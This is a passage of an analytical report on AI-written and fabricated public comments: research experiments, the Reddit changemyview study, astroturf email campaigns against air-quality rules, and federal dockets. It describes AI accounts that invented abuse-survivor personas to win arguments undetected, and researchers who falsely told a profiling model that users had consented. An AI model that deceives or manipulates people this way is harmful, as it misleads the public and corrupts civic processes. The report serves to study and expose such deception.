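
A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the students' letters were also fake, since no constituent had sent them. Some legislators told the researchers afterwards that their districts were so small that they could spot a false letter from the name alone. They would have ignored both kinds of letter, and this would not have shown up in the gap between the two reply rates. The experiment therefore compared GPT-3's fake letters with undergraduates' fake letters, but compared neither with letters from real voters. A reply is also a weak sign that a legislator believed the letter. Offices left more than four out of five letters of both kinds unanswered, and a polite reply commits a legislator to nothing. Kreps and Kriner wanted to know whether language models could distort the legislative agenda, but they did not track what legislators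 later did about the issues.

The legislators' comments are still the best evidence here of how officials detect a fake. One noticed an email that began "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." Others noticed that emails lacked the local details their constituents normally mention. Kreps found it heartening that legislators knew their constituents' voices so well, although the reply rates suggest that many offices did not notice anything. A 2020 model made the Rebecca Johnson mistake, which is a poor guide to what legislators receive now. The lack of local detail is a more durable clue, but a campaign can avoid it by giving the model some facts about the district.

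Some legislators objected to being included in the experiment. In *There probably needs to be a law*, the radio host Erickson took up the complaint of Daniel Linville, who chaired the technology committee of West Virginia's House of Delegates. Many state legislators have other jobs and share a few staff, and Linville said that he and others had spent time on people who did not exist. He also said that Kreps had not answered his inquiries. Erickson wrote incorrectly that AI had generated all the letters, but the complaint applies equally to those written by students. If equal numbers of AI and student letters were sent, the reply rates imply that legislators and their staff wrote about 5,300 replies to invented constituents.

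### Undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview

Neither experiment tested whether AI-written text changed anyone's mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards its author a "delta", which leaves a public record of changed views.

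Between November 2024 and March 2025 the researchers answered 1,061 posts through accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unsigned draft, describes the system. A model discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, and the system assigned each remaining post at random to one of three methods. In the "generic" method, the models saw only the post. In the "personalised" method, another model first read the poster's last 100 contributions and guessed their sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the "community aligned" method, a model trained on past delta-winning comments wrote in the forum's style. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and a further model compared them in pairs until one was left. A researcher checked the text, and an account posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

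| Method | Share of comments that won a delta | 95 percent confidence interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88th | 75th |
| All human comments | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The last row is a low baseline because it includes every direct reply to a post, however hasty, whereas the AI accounts posted the best of 16 attempts. The percentiles are a fairer test, comparing the AI accounts with users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, and with the experts among them, who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that. The generic method still outperformed all but a few of the experts.

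The researchers left out posts that were later deleted, which removed 583 of the 1,061. Unconvinced posters may have been more likely to delete their threads, which would make the AI accounts look more persuasive than they were. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 AI comments won deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts would have produced another, the rate would be 70 in 1,061, or 6.6 percent, still more than double the human figure. The AI advantage is therefore probably real, but the "three to six times" estimate is less certain than it sounds.

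Deltas are harder to interpret. People come to this forum asking to be argued with, and some give deltas for a point they had overlooked while keeping most of their opinion. Nobody checked later whether people still held their new views. The data also show no detectable benefit from profiling, as the intervals for the personalised and generic methods overlap almost entirely.

Some of the accounts supported their arguments with invented life stories. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one claimed to be a man who had survived statutory rape, another wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The draft does not report results separately for comments with and without such stories, so readers cannot tell how many of the deltas went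 to comments that used them.

According to the draft, no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. That is significant because the accounts had posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. But unlike Weiss's readers, these users had not been asked to look for AI, and some may have had doubts without posting them.

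### The moderators' complaint and the university's response

The forum's volunteer moderators told its users about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and the subject's importance made it "crucial to conduct a study of this kind".

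The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university's ethics commission replied that it had issued the principal investigator a formal warning. It considered the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be "not proportionate to the importance of the insights". It also had no power to block publication. The researchers later decided not to publish, and the university did not disclose their names.

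The draft describes the study as approved by the university's ethics committee. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the rules. They also falsely told the profiling model that the Reddit users had given informed consent and that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy.

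Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and refined its tools for finding similar accounts. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling but first had to establish whether the university or individual researchers were responsible. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

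Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell thought it had harmed the forum, whose users could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. The moderators had helped with other studies, and they pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone.

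The bioethicist Samia Hurst, of the University of Geneva, took a more measured view in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She accepted that researchers may sometimes proceed without participants' consent if the risk is low, no other method will answer the question and the knowledge is worth it. She said they must then tell the participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a study in a school needs the school's permission. The trauma counsellor persona would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, though she admitted that she might not have foreseen it.

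That standard seems right, and it distinguishes the three experiments better than deception alone does. Weiss deceived a public agency, but he promptly told it and gave it the means to undo the damage. Kreps and Kriner discussed the letters with some legislators afterwards, though evidently not to Linville's satisfaction. The Zurich team planned to tell the forum once the study was over, but it had invented victims of abuse for an audience that may have included real ones, and telling the forum afterwards could not undo conversations people had already had.

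### What gave the fakes away

People in these experiments who recognised a fake mostly relied on something other than its style. The legislators knew the families in their districts, or noticed that a supposed local mentioned nothing local. Weiss's readers had only the text and did no better than chance at spotting fakes.

This puts a federal agency in a worse position than a state legislator from a small town, because the agency's staff receive comments from all over the country and do not recognize the names. If a campaign uses real people's names without their consent, as the industry's contractors did in 2017, the only check left is to ask those people.

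Weiss's experiment and Kreps and Kriner's both used language models that are now obsolete. Weiss had to discard half of what GPT-2 wrote, which he would not need to do with a current model. Bridget Dooling, one of Balla's co-authors, told Nextgov/FCW that millions of unique and substantive comments could strain agencies' staff. Better models make it easier to produce comments on that scale, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they make the comments easier to detect.

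### From persuasion to influence

The Zurich team used models from 2024. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, later compared newer systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the humans chose the topic, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI systems also raised nearly three times as much for the charity Save the Children as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm. Much of the advantage came from delivering a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length.

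A chatbot's ability to persuade people in a conversation does not translate directly into real-world influence. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve than the laboratory results imply.

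That is reassuring about voters, but less so about these institutions. Someone chatting with an assistant may go weeks without mentioning tax policy, but in a docket or an engineering group the subject is always under discussion, and readers have to deal with what others write about it. Simon also distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them, as the invented survivors on Reddit did.

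None of these researchers followed a decision by an agency or a standards body, so the size of the effect on an actual rule or protocol is a guess. The effect probably differs between rules and protocols. A comment to a regulator is a single document that nobody answers until the final rule, which leaves little room for the quick back-and-forth in which AI systems did best. An IETF mailing list is more like a slow conversation, where an engineer can take a day to check a claim before replying. An AI's speed would matter less there, but its ability to keep writing long, well-informed replies to everyone who objected would matter just as much.

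## The campaign against Southern California's gas heater rules

On 6 June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7 to 5 against two rules that would have encouraged households to replace gas heaters with electric ones. The district regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, sent through a software company that a political consultant had hired. Unlike the experiments with language models, this campaign targeted a real decision, but nobody outside it knows for certain who wrote the messages.

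### What the rules would have done

Rule 1111 covers gas furnaces and Rule 1121 covers gas water heaters. Both emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the proposed changes set manufacturers a target of making electric heat pumps 30 percent of their heater sales by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance, which they would probably have passed on to customers. Customers could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs by 2053.

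District staff worked on the rules for nearly two years. The board delayed the vote once and softened the proposal after complaints about cost. According to *'Putting profit over people'*, a news article reposted on e-mc2.gr, staff reported that many opposing letters contained errors, such as the claim that homeowners would have to switch entirely to electric appliances.

### The consultant and the vendor

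Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at the large lobbying firm California Strategies, organised the emails. The firm's clients include Sempra, the parent company of the utility Southern California Gas (SoCalGas). Klink hired CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that sells software and data for contacting officials and advertises itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Such firms, known as advocacy vendors, recruit people and send messages to officials in their names.

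Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from a sponsored interview that Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, gave to Campaigns and Elections in August 2025, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Klink said he had needed "real emails from real voters" quickly, on a technical subject. CiviClick rewrote the rules in everyday language, picked out residents likely to respond, and told him, "these are the results that we guarantee". Halfway through the campaign, the district amended the rules, and its staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. Klink ran a second round, which he said produced three times as many messages as the first. Clevinger said CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people from its "database of advocates", or roughly 25 people for every message.

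South Coast AQMD posted the messages in batches in its list of letters. The two largest by far were 9,331 messages on 13 March 2025 and 14,369 on 3 June, three days before the vote. The list does not identify the sender of either batch. Their total is consistent with the claim of more than 20,000, but the second batch is only about one and a half times the size of the first, so either Klink's "three times" is inexact or some of these messages came from elsewhere.

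From December 2024 to the vote, the other batches contained about 2,700 messages against the rules and 5,900 in favour, a lead of about two to one for supporters. Whoever sent the two large batches reversed this apparent balance of opinion, putting opponents ahead by more than four to one. Supporters organised too, and two of their batches, totalling 1,560 messages, came from the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Some people may appear in more than one batch.

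The posted file for the June batch is 960 kilobytes, about 67 bytes per message. That is too small to hold the letters, so it is presumably a list of senders. A visitor to the website could count the opponents but could not compare the wording of their letters the way Kao had compared comments to the FCC.

A vendor that guarantees a number of messages has a reason to fabricate some if too few people respond, as the lead-generation firms did in 2017. The guarantee does not show that CiviClick did so. Klink has not said who paid for the campaign or what it cost, and Clevinger said only that Klink "raised the money". Klink's lobbying firm lists Sempra as a client, which suggests a possible source, but no published record shows that Sempra or SoCalGas paid.

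### What five replies can show

District staff noticed that one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own agency had written, and that several emails under different people's names came from a single CiviClick address. The shared address shows that CiviClick handled the messages, but it doesn't show whether the people named had agreed to them, since a platform might send every client's letters from its own server.

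The district's cybersecurity team therefore contacted 172 of the people named. Of the five who answered, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. The district could not reach a definitive conclusion about the rest.

Three of the five names were false, but five replies are too few to show that most of the emails were. If the five were a random draw from everyone named, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the share of false names would be 14.7 to 94.7 percent, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 of 20,000 emails. At the low end, five people would include three or more false names 2.5 percent of the time, and at the high end they would include three or fewer equally often.

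Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because the five people were the 3 percent who chose to reply, not a random sample. The false share of the whole sample could be anywhere from 1.7 percent, if all 167 people who didn't reply had sent their emails, to 98.8 percent, if none of them had. As in the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2017 survey, people whose names were misused may have been more likely to reply, which would make the false share look too high. But if a campaign used dead or abandoned email addresses, nobody would have replied to object, and the share would look too low. Some people may also have clicked through a form months earlier and forgotten about it.

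A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four people on the list, and all four said they had not sent emails, according to a *Fast Company* article reposted on QOSHE as *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). The Sierra Club had supported the rules, and nobody has explained how the campaigner chose whom to call. These denials make it more likely that the three people who told the district they hadn't sent emails had not simply forgotten, but they don't help to estimate what share of the people on the list did not send emails.

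About 100 replies from a random sample would have brought the margin of error down to ten percentage points either way. At the same reply rate, that would have taken some 3,300 emails. Sending more emails would not have removed the bias from the low reply rate, though. To do that, the district would have had to keep contacting a small random sample by phone or letter until most of them answered. In March 2026, nine months after the vote, Nastri told the board that staff were considering a more "aggressive" check.

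### Whether AI wrote the emails

The *Los Angeles Times* first reported the story on 17 February 2026, using public records requests. Government Technology republished it under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which presents AI authorship as fact. The reporters were more careful in the article, writing that a platform "powered by artificial intelligence" had generated the messages but that it was "not clear how AI was deployed in the campaign". CiviClick had not answered their questions.

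Clevinger has since told the *Times* and Takemura that CiviClick did not use AI tools in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI for personalising messages. The company also denies sending any email without consent. It says its AI adapts emails to real people's answers to questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget. Such emails would be AI-assisted contributions rather than fakes. The company also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond.

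There are reasons to doubt the denial. CiviClick advertises an AI message generator with "auto-randomizing" text and unlimited subject lines, according to Futurism. In the sponsored interview, Clevinger boasted that, unlike platforms that push form letters, his firm "drove personalized 1-to-1 messages" and told individual stories at a "uniquely granular level". Without AI, personalizing 20,000 messages would take either a template or a great deal of writing by the senders. A template is plausible, as the 1.3 million varied letters sent to the FCC showed in 2017, and a salesman may call a form letter with the recipient's town filled in "personalized". Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial but offered no further evidence.

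According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district examined language patterns and metadata and contacted people, but it did not establish that AI had written the emails. CiviClick's records, which nobody has published, could probably settle the matter because they should show which software drafted each message and when each sender approved it.

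People stated the accusation more firmly as they repeated it. A coalition of California local governments told legislators that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the emails. A state senator put the number of AI-generated comments at "at least" 20,000. Planning Magazine reported a widespread belief that autonomous AI agents had affected the vote. The *Times* had reported none of this. On the published evidence, AI use in this campaign is suspected but not proven. The findings about the disowned names, the hired vendor and the undisclosed funder hold whether or not AI was used.

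### The other pressures on the board

Klink told the *Times* that the emails were part of a larger effort. He said nearly 40 local governments, almost 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor had opposed the rules. He also said CiviClick had made it easy for residents to tell the board about costs that the district had explained badly. In the sponsored interview, he said one of the rules covered air conditioners, but neither did.

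The district's list confirms that many cities wrote in, but several governments had copied their letters onto their own letterhead from a draft by a consultant for BizFed, a Los Angeles County business federation. Lake Forest, Loma Linda and the Orange County Council of Governments sent almost identical versions. These letters misled readers about who had written them, but the signatories had agreed to send them. SoCalGas and allied groups also urged mayors to write and testify, and spread misleading information about the rules, according to Takemura.

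In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the US Attorney in Los Angeles, warned the board that his office would sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The Justice Department's letter reached the district on 5 June, the day before the meeting. The threat was credible because a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, many of them worried about the cost of rewiring their homes. Others held signs in favour of the rules.

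The *Times* wrote that the emails "almost certainly" influenced the board, citing agency insiders who said an ordinary agenda item draws a handful of comments. Klink said CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but he was speaking in an advertisement for it. The district's spokeswoman could not say whether the emails had swayed anyone. Many board members are county supervisors or city councillors, who also have their own voters to consider. Clevinger said the campaign had won by one vote, but one member's switch would have produced a tie, and reversing the result would have taken two. With so small a margin, any of these pressures might have been decisive, and the public evidence does not show how much each mattered. The board sent the rules back to a committee, which as of March 2026 had set no date for returning to them.

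### Similar emails in the Bay Area and North Carolina

A smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area used another vendor, Speak4, which also advertises its AI. The Bay Area Air District was considering how to apply a rule that would gradually replace gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes, and emails to its board urged more study of the costs. The Sierra Club (2026) traced the campaign to the Common Sense Coalition, an industry association supported by the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron and other oil companies. Ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had never sent the comments filed under their names. Here too, nobody has shown what, if anything, Speak4's AI did.

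*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 letters came from the software company. In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended a one-year delay, and the Council claimed victory. Lobbying disclosures show that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council did not answer questions about what the money was for. Takemura dates the Speak4 emails to 2025, so the payment came after the messages that people disowned, but while the Council was still campaigning against the rule.

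The campaign was less successful in the Bay Area than in Los Angeles. The air district's board decided on 13 May to move forward with the rule, according to *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026), a statement from Evergreen Action, a climate group that backs the rule. In October, Green still described the rule's fate as open.

CiviClick's emails in North Carolina probably hurt its client. In 2025 the pipeline company Williams wanted to lay 24 miles of new pipe through Forsyth County. The seven county commissioners received hundreds of nearly identical messages of support, one of them from "sexdemon@mocospace.com", according to E&E News' *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*. Two commissioners replied, and the people who answered them did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

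Carolina Political Review (2025) relays the company's explanation that residents had sent the emails themselves from a web page where they could check the draft first. But Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for Williams, told the board that the company had engaged "groups" whose contacts had opted in because they supported energy infrastructure. When commissioners pressed him, he did not confirm that every sender had agreed to the particular message. Some addresses sent it more than once. Someone who opts in because they support energy infrastructure has not endorsed a letter about a particular pipeline. CiviClick's "database of advocates" may work the same way, in which case CiviClick and the people who disowned their emails could both be telling the truth as they understood it.

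The commissioners checked authorship the easiest way, by replying to the senders. This worked because a county politician who gets an unusual letter can write back. The emails were so alike that they could have been written without AI.

### Investigations in California and New Mexico

In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast emails (Sierra Club, *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI*, 2026). State legislators joined the request in March (Sierra Club, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). Similar requests about Speak4 went to Bonta and three Bay Area district attorneys. When Takemura wrote in March, none of the officials asked to investigate the South Coast emails had opened a formal investigation.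 The South Coast district was considering a secure comment portal and, by June, also a check that every commenter is human.

New Mexico's response went much further. Its Environment Department had invited comments on an air permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI that would run on natural gas. In June 2026 residents said their names had appeared on supportive comments after canvassers for the project approached them. Several elected officials then made the same complaint, and Attorney General Raúl Torrez opened an investigation. In August the department changed its comment portal, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

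*New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments* (Bowling, 2026) reports that Torrez's office analysed all 17,419 comments instead of a sample. About 60 percent contained the same letter in favour of the project, sent from some 9,000 internet addresses. Most of those addresses sent one comment each, as genuine supporters would, but most of the letters gave out-of-state phone numbers. About 4,700 other comments, mostly opposed to the project, came from only 17 addresses. They could have been fabricated, or an advocacy group's website could have forwarded its members' letters.

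The strongest finding concerned only 22 comments, which one computer had filed in the names of officials, local governments and organisations. Several of those officials told Torrez that they had not written or authorised them. Officials are easy to reach and likely to answer, so contacting them was a more dependable check than South Coast's 172 emails.

In October Torrez asked the department to preserve its records, mark the suspect comments as unverified and consider reopening the comment period. He wrote that his letter "does not establish who is responsible for any particular comment", and he made no claim about anyone's intent. He also did not claim that AI had written any of the comments, since his case did not depend on it.

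### California's law on AI in public comment

California's legislature, by contrast, concentrated on AI. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 on 18 February 2026, one day after the *Times* story. Planning Magazine credited the South Coast affair with prompting the bill, but one day leaves little time to draft one, and the bill's findings also refer to a British service that uses AI to write objections to planning applications. Both houses passed the bill with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September.

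The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), provides that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under seven state statutes covering matters such as open meetings, public records and rulemaking. It forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to "falsely represent that a natural person" took part in a government proceeding. People may still use AI to help with their own comments, as long as they do not file far more than a person ordinarily would. Agencies may use certain tools to detect AI.

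Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they said it put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). They look right about fraud in the South Coast case. The new prohibition applies only if the sender used AI, which CiviClick denies doing. A vendor that copied names from a purchased list and sent form letters with ordinary software, as the contractors did in 2017, would fall outside it, though other fraud laws might apply. The section also sets no penalty of its own. The detection tools it refers to come from an earlier state law that requires AI developers to offer them for images, audio and video, so they would not help with emails.

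Senator Christopher Cabaldon said "Public comment is not for sale in California" in his office's press release *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward*. But SB 1159 does not stop a consultant from hiring a vendor to deliver a guaranteed number of emails, and it does not require either of them to tell the agency who is paying.

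## Federal dockets from 2023 to 2026

SB 1159 governs proceedings in California, but federal agencies run much larger dockets. Between 2023 and 2026, three federal proposals raised largely unrelated problems. Some people who commented to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on cryptocurrency disclosed that they had used AI. Someone sent the Labor Department thousands of letters about retirement savings under names that included those of dead people, but there was no sign of AI use. For a White House proposal on research grants, the comment total on Regulations.gov was three times the number of comments the public could read there.

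### AI-written comments at the tax agency

In August 2023 the IRS and its parent department, the Treasury, proposed making brokers report their customers' sales of cryptocurrency and other digital assets. The proposal received 44,821 comments, far more than is usual for a tax proposal. For *Tax Regulations* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, picked ten tax proposals at random, and half of them had received 11 comments or fewer.

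IRS officials told GAO that members of the public had used AI to write some of these comments, and the auditors found commenters who reported doing so. The IRS said in January 2026 that it had no means of identifying text written with AI, so the only recorded cases are those the writers disclosed. These are also the least worrying cases, because the writers did not mislead the agency about the wording and may well hold the opinions they submitted, which would make their comments AI-assisted contributions. Nobody knows how many others used AI without disclosing it, and the number could be a handful or tens of thousands. Other commenters complained that AI submissions had "spammed" the agency and would make their own concerns harder to hear, but they could not measure the problem either.

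The officials complained about workload. They said that an AI writes a different letter for each person, even when they all make the same point, and that staff must consider every unique comment, whether or not AI wrote it. At two minutes each, 44,821 comments would take one person about 1,500 hours, or 37 working weeks.

The IRS owns software, bought for lawsuits, that finds identical and nearly identical documents. GAO found that it helped staff pick out duplicates on this docket and sort comments by how closely they addressed the proposal. Varied wording therefore made duplicates harder to find, but the software still found some. GAO gives no figure for how many it caught or missed. The agency had used the software on only about five proposed tax rules. Officials sometimes thought it slower than reading by hand, because someone first had to upload the comments and set up accounts. The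 IRS had no AI tool for analysing comments, and its lawyers said they would first need to assess whether AI analysis satisfied the Administrative Procedure Act.

Officials also said that the number of comments did not substantially change their timetable and that they had enough staff at the time. The dates are consistent with this. The Treasury and the IRS issued the first part of the final rule in July 2024, a little over ten months after the proposal, and the second part that December. A proposal on tax credits for clean hydrogen, which drew 29,989 comments after interest groups gave their members templates, took just over a year to finalize. However, the officials were judging their own performance, and GAO reports no staff hours that could be used to check their claims. In 2025 Congress and the president annulled the part of the final rule issued in December 2024.

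GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for identifying, documenting and dealing with mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury refused, saying its existing guidelines reflected long experience with mass comments and were deliberately flexible. GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on the subject, and it still lists the recommendation as open. The Treasury is partly right, since a policy of flagging AI-written comments would be hard to follow at an agency that cannot recognise them. But even without detection, a policy could set out when staff should use the software, how they should group comments that make one argument in different words, and how they should report the totals to the public.

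### Dead people's names on the 401(k) proposal

In March 2026 the Labor Department proposed a rule on 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. The fiduciaries who choose a plan's investments must by law act prudently on savers' behalf, and savers can sue them for choosing badly. The proposed rule, *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), offered a safe harbor under which fiduciaries would be presumed prudent if they properly weighed six factors, including fees and how easily an investment can be sold.

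The proposal carried out an order President Trump signed in August 2025 to open these plans to private equity, cryptocurrency and other alternatives to ordinary shares and bonds. The accounts held $10.8 trillion at the end of June 2026, according to *DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments* (Almazora, 2026). Private fund managers had a great deal to gain, as did employers who wanted fewer lawsuits.

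The US Department of Labor received more than 47,000 comments on its proposed 401(k) rule. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that welcomed the proposal, analysed them in *U.S. DOL's 401(k) Rule Analysis of Public Comments* (2026). About 43,000 were form letters, with about 31,000 against the rule and 12,000 for it. Several thousand more were short individual notes. Only 222 comments ran to 500 words or more, and these favoured the rule by 121 to 101. The firm wrote that organisations on both sides had supplied the templates for the form letters.

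Bloomberg News reporters compared the texts, filing dates and personal details of the 12,000 supporting letters, then tried to reach the people named. Bloomberg published its findings on 13 August.

The letters followed five templates, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People*. Letters from the same template matched down to the punctuation and line breaks, and the only obvious difference was the name. One template praised "democratizing" access to private markets, another was written as if by a retiree, and a third always began by thanking President Trump. Nearly all of the 30,000 opposing comments included details such as a city, a state or an email address, but the supporting letters had none. The supporting letters arrived in almost equal numbers each day from 29 April to 5 May and then stopped.

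Most of this has possible innocent explanations. Form letters are meant to be alike. People answering an appeal tend to respond in a rush that tails off, not at an even rate of about 1,700 letters a day through a weekend, but a vendor with a list of genuine supporters might also upload their letters in equal daily batches. The missing email addresses are harder to explain, because an honest recruiter would normally collect them and could use them to show that the supporters were real.

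Leaving out the addresses also made the letters harder to check. In 2017, reporters had traced stolen names to a data breach through the email addresses filed with them. A comment signed only "Mary Johnson" could have come from any of thousands of people, so a reporter can disprove it only by finding all of them. Rare names are easier to check. A comment filed in May 2026 carried the name of Danna Oderman, who had died the previous December. Bloomberg searched public records nationwide and found no one else with that name. Her son said she would never have used such language. Another May comment carried the name of Lyngrid Rawlings, an educator and former US Foreign Service officer who died in 2024. Karl Giberson, a retired professor, said the comment under his name did not reflect his views at all.

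Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) reports that its reporters tried to contact dozens of people and found five cases in total in which the person named, or a relative, said the comment was not theirs. Five cases cannot show what share of the 12,000 letters is false, just as three denials could not for the South Coast emails. But two of the five are stronger evidence than anything in the South Coast case. Someone who denies sending an email may have forgotten clicking on a form, whereas Oderman and Rawlings both died before the department published its proposal, so neither can have agreed to a letter about it. Whoever filed the comments probably took the names from an older list. The matching format and steady schedule suggest a single sender, in which case the other names may well have come from the same list. The whole batch is therefore doubtful,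 though the evidence proves only a few of the letters false.

Nobody has identified the sender. Bloomberg's reporters asked more than two dozen investment firms, trade groups and advocacy organisations that had announced their support for the rule, and none said it had information about who was behind the letters. Gibson Dunn's remark about templates from organisations therefore remains unconfirmed for the supporting side. The sender may have had a commercial motive, but a political group or an individual admirer of the president could also have had the list and the five letters.

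There is no evidence of AI either. Combining five fixed texts with a list of names takes only a mail merge, the office software feature that prints one letter to many people. The method was cruder than that of the broadband industry's contractors, who had varied the wording of a million of their letters nine years earlier.

The department had also received comments under false names before. In 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* surveyed 345 people whose names appeared on comments about an earlier Labor Department rule on the duties of financial advisers. InvestmentNews' *Fake comments hit regulators seeking input on proposed rules* (2017) reported that 50 people replied and 20 of them (40 percent) said they had not posted the comment. Those who replied may not be representative, but the survey concerned the same department and a similar dispute over retirement savings.

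### What the 401(k) letters changed

Unlike the two large batches of emails in Los Angeles, the 12,000 letters did not reverse the balance of opinion. With them, 28 percent of the form letters were supportive, but almost all would have been hostile without them if Bloomberg and Gibson Dunn counted the same letters, as they appear to have done. A reader of the docket would have seen a lopsided argument where there may have been almost no organised popular support.

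Some of that impression probably reached the press. In early June, before anyone had questioned the letters, Axios' *Trump rule for private equity in 401(k)s gets 40k comments* (2026) reported that thousands of the supporting comments mentioned the "democratization" of alternative assets. One of the five templates was built around that word, but it also appears in the title of the president's order, so genuine supporters would have used it too. An outlet summarising the docket had no quick way to tell the template letters from genuine comments.

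The letters are less likely to have affected the rule. The president had ordered the policy before the comment period began, and the changes the department later made correspond to arguments in signed letters. The US Chamber of Commerce had asked it to clarify that the safe harbor was not the only way to act prudently, and the final rule makes the safe harbor optional. Business groups had worried that courts would treat the proposal's worked examples as requirements, and the department moved the detailed ones out of the rule's text. It also dropped the word "presumed" after critics said the proposal amounted to ticking boxes, though it kept a statement that fiduciaries' judgment deserves deference. Many commenters asked for similar things, so nobody can trace a change to a single letter. But the identical letters gave the department's staff no new argument to respond to.

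In September, Representatives Bobby Scott and Jamie Raskin and Senator Bernie Sanders asked federal investigators to examine the comment record. Scott wrote that the letters raised "legitimate questions" about whether someone had corrupted the comment process. The department sent its final rule to the White House for review on 5 November (*The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans*, 2026), twelve weeks after Bloomberg's article. It issued the rule on 8 December and said it had reviewed more than 47,000 comments, a total that includes the disputed ones. Almazora's account of the final rule describes the lawmakers' complaint but mentions no step by the department to verify the names or mark the letters.

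### A counter that anyone could raise by a million

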